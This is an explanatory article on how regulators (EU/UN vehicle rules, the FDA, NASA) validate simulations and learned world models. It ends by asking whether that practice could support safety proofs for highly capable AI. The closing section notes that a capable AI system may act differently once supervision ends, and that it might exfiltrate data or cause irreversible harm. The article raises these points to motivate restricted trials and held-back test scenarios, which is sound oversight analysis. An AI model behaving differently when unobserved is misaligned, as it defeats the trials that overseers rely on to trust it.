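In Europe, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, and its current consolidated text dates from March 2026. Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence. The simulation company Claytex explains in *AVS #6* that they must first validate each part of the simulation, such as the sensors and the weather, and then the parts together, using data from real tests.

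The regulation, as adopted in 2022, mentioned 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative target, while allowing manufacturers to use other measures. By the rule of three, showing this through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 3,400 years for one vehicle, which helps explain the interest in simulation. But the target is for the risk from the vehicle, so a manufacturer can't tell from it how accurate the simulator has to be.

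In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving, to suit countries with different approval systems. One is a UN Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists as number 185. The other is a global technical regulation. Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United States and six other countries voted for it, and three abstained, according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

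According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), both regulations depend less on fixed pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management system, monitoring on the road, and a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. UN News (2026) reports that virtual tests must meet strict credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs also records an amendment to the global regulation that requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

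This approach makes sense for a task as varied as driving, because a manufacturer could tune a car to pass any fixed list of tests. But two authorities may reach different verdicts on the same evidence. The forum's experts are writing guidance to reduce such differences, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) listed a draft for review in September 2026.

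### Where the regimes agree and differ

The FDA, NASA and the vehicle regulators all tie their trust in a model to a stated use and want its limits in writing. None of them has a general figure for how accurate a model must be, comparable to the 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures of airliners. Instead, people decide whether a model is accurate enough, at different points and with different powers. The FDA's guidance is a set of recommendations, but a manufacturer still needs the agency's permission for its device. NASA both builds spacecraft and judges the models behind them, so it has a technical authority approve the acceptance criteria. Vehicle regulators keep collecting evidence after approval, through reports from cars on the road.

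The regulators also differ on whether validation needs independent data. NASA's higher grades for validation require a comparison with measurements or a better model, whereas the FDA will consider a submission without a separate validation test if other evidence makes up for the lack of one. They all expect models to change. NASA's 2024 revision added a requirement to track defects in models, which would cover an error like the missing hypoglycaemia.

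### Proposals for learned world models

The FDA's device guidance excludes stand-alone machine learning, but the agency has since adapted that guidance's main ideas to AI. Its draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out seven steps for evaluating AI models that produce evidence on drugs. The steps use the question of interest, context of use and model risk from V&V 40, and the draft adds that training data should be relevant and reliable.

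BioSpace's *FDA’s New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement* describes an FDA example in which a drug can have a life-threatening side effect and an AI model is used to decide which trial participants are at low enough risk to go home. The model's influence is high because nothing else informs the decision, and the decision's consequence is high because a participant wrongly sent home could die.

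In February, NASA (2026) approved a handbook that applies the agency's standard to AI models that predict how a real system will respond. Under the handbook, engineers should test such a model on data independent of its training data, and check that the training data include abnormal conditions and are not "too clean" to prepare the model for noisy inputs. For the robot, that would rule out training only on perfect sensor readings from a dry floor.

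NASA also suggests showing that there are enough data to fit every parameter of the AI model with the necessary confidence. Large networks could hardly do this, because many different parameter values can give almost the same predictions. Evidence about the predictions seems more useful. The handbook acknowledges that evaluation may be impossible when a developer releases a model's weights but not its training data.

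*World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, a July 2026 proposal from Stanford Law School, argues that rules about what an AI system says or does are not enough when other systems are trained and certified inside a learned environment, because one error in that environment can spread to all of them. Deployers would have to validate the environment for its intended use before deployment, and run real-world tests on any system trained in simulation. The duty would depend on how a model is used, not on its type, so it would cover a video generator used to certify a robot.

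The proposal also calls for a time-stamped record of what the system perceived, inferred and did, along with the versions of the model and simulator. After a collision, such a record could show whether the robot failed to detect the water or detected it but predicted the braking wrongly. The proposal sets no thresholds and describes a rigid regime as premature because the science of evaluating world models is incomplete.

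Zou points out that a simulator, a planner, a run-time monitor and a safety case may each describe the same operating limits differently, a problem that none of these rules solves. The robot's proof might permit floors that its monitor treats as too slippery, or, worse, the monitor might permit floors that the proof excludes. Zou proposes "structural causal world models", which would represent assumptions and causes explicitly and serve every stage from design to operation. The proposal is at an early stage and has no test results yet.

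### Can the same practice support a proof about a highly capable AI?

Much of this practice transfers directly to AI systems with narrow jobs. An insulin pump controller, for example, has a clear purpose, measurable outputs and a series of supervised trials ahead of it. The practice is harder to apply to a highly capable system that works in many settings. "Will it cause a catastrophe?" is the kind of broad question that the FDA tells manufacturers to avoid. "Can it send data out of this building through any of these network connections?" is narrow enough, and engineers could test a model of the network against the real one, but the answer would not cover what the system might do through people.

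Under NASA's grades, the evidence for a broad model would be weak at first. NASA rates a model's influence on a decision as controlling if nobody has run the system or anything similar in the intended environment and there is no other credible model. If a catastrophe is also possible, the decision falls in the strictest part of the table. Yet the model could score at most 1 for familiarity, because this would be its first use.

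The guarantee of (1 − ε)ⁿ requires a limit, ε, on how often the model is wrong, and even a good grade doesn't provide one. Regulators can do without this limit because they are usually deciding whether to take the next step, with more evidence to come. Developers who want a numerical guarantee would also have to count independent trials under realistic conditions.

Learning from incidents also requires that people notice the first errors and survive them. The diabetes simulator's developers could correct it because the trials measured glucose in real patients. An AI system with wide access might do irreversible harm the first time its world model is wrong. Supervised trials may also be less informative for AI systems. A patient's metabolism works the same way whether or not a doctor is watching, but a capable AI system and the people around it may act differently once the supervision ends.

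A regulator could still follow the diabetes case closely. It could accept a world model only as grounds for starting a restricted trial, in which the AI system has few powers and staff can undo its actions. A separate body could hold the test scenarios so that developers cannot tune their systems to them. The regulator would use the proof to help decide whether to allow the trial, and wider use would depend on the trial's results.
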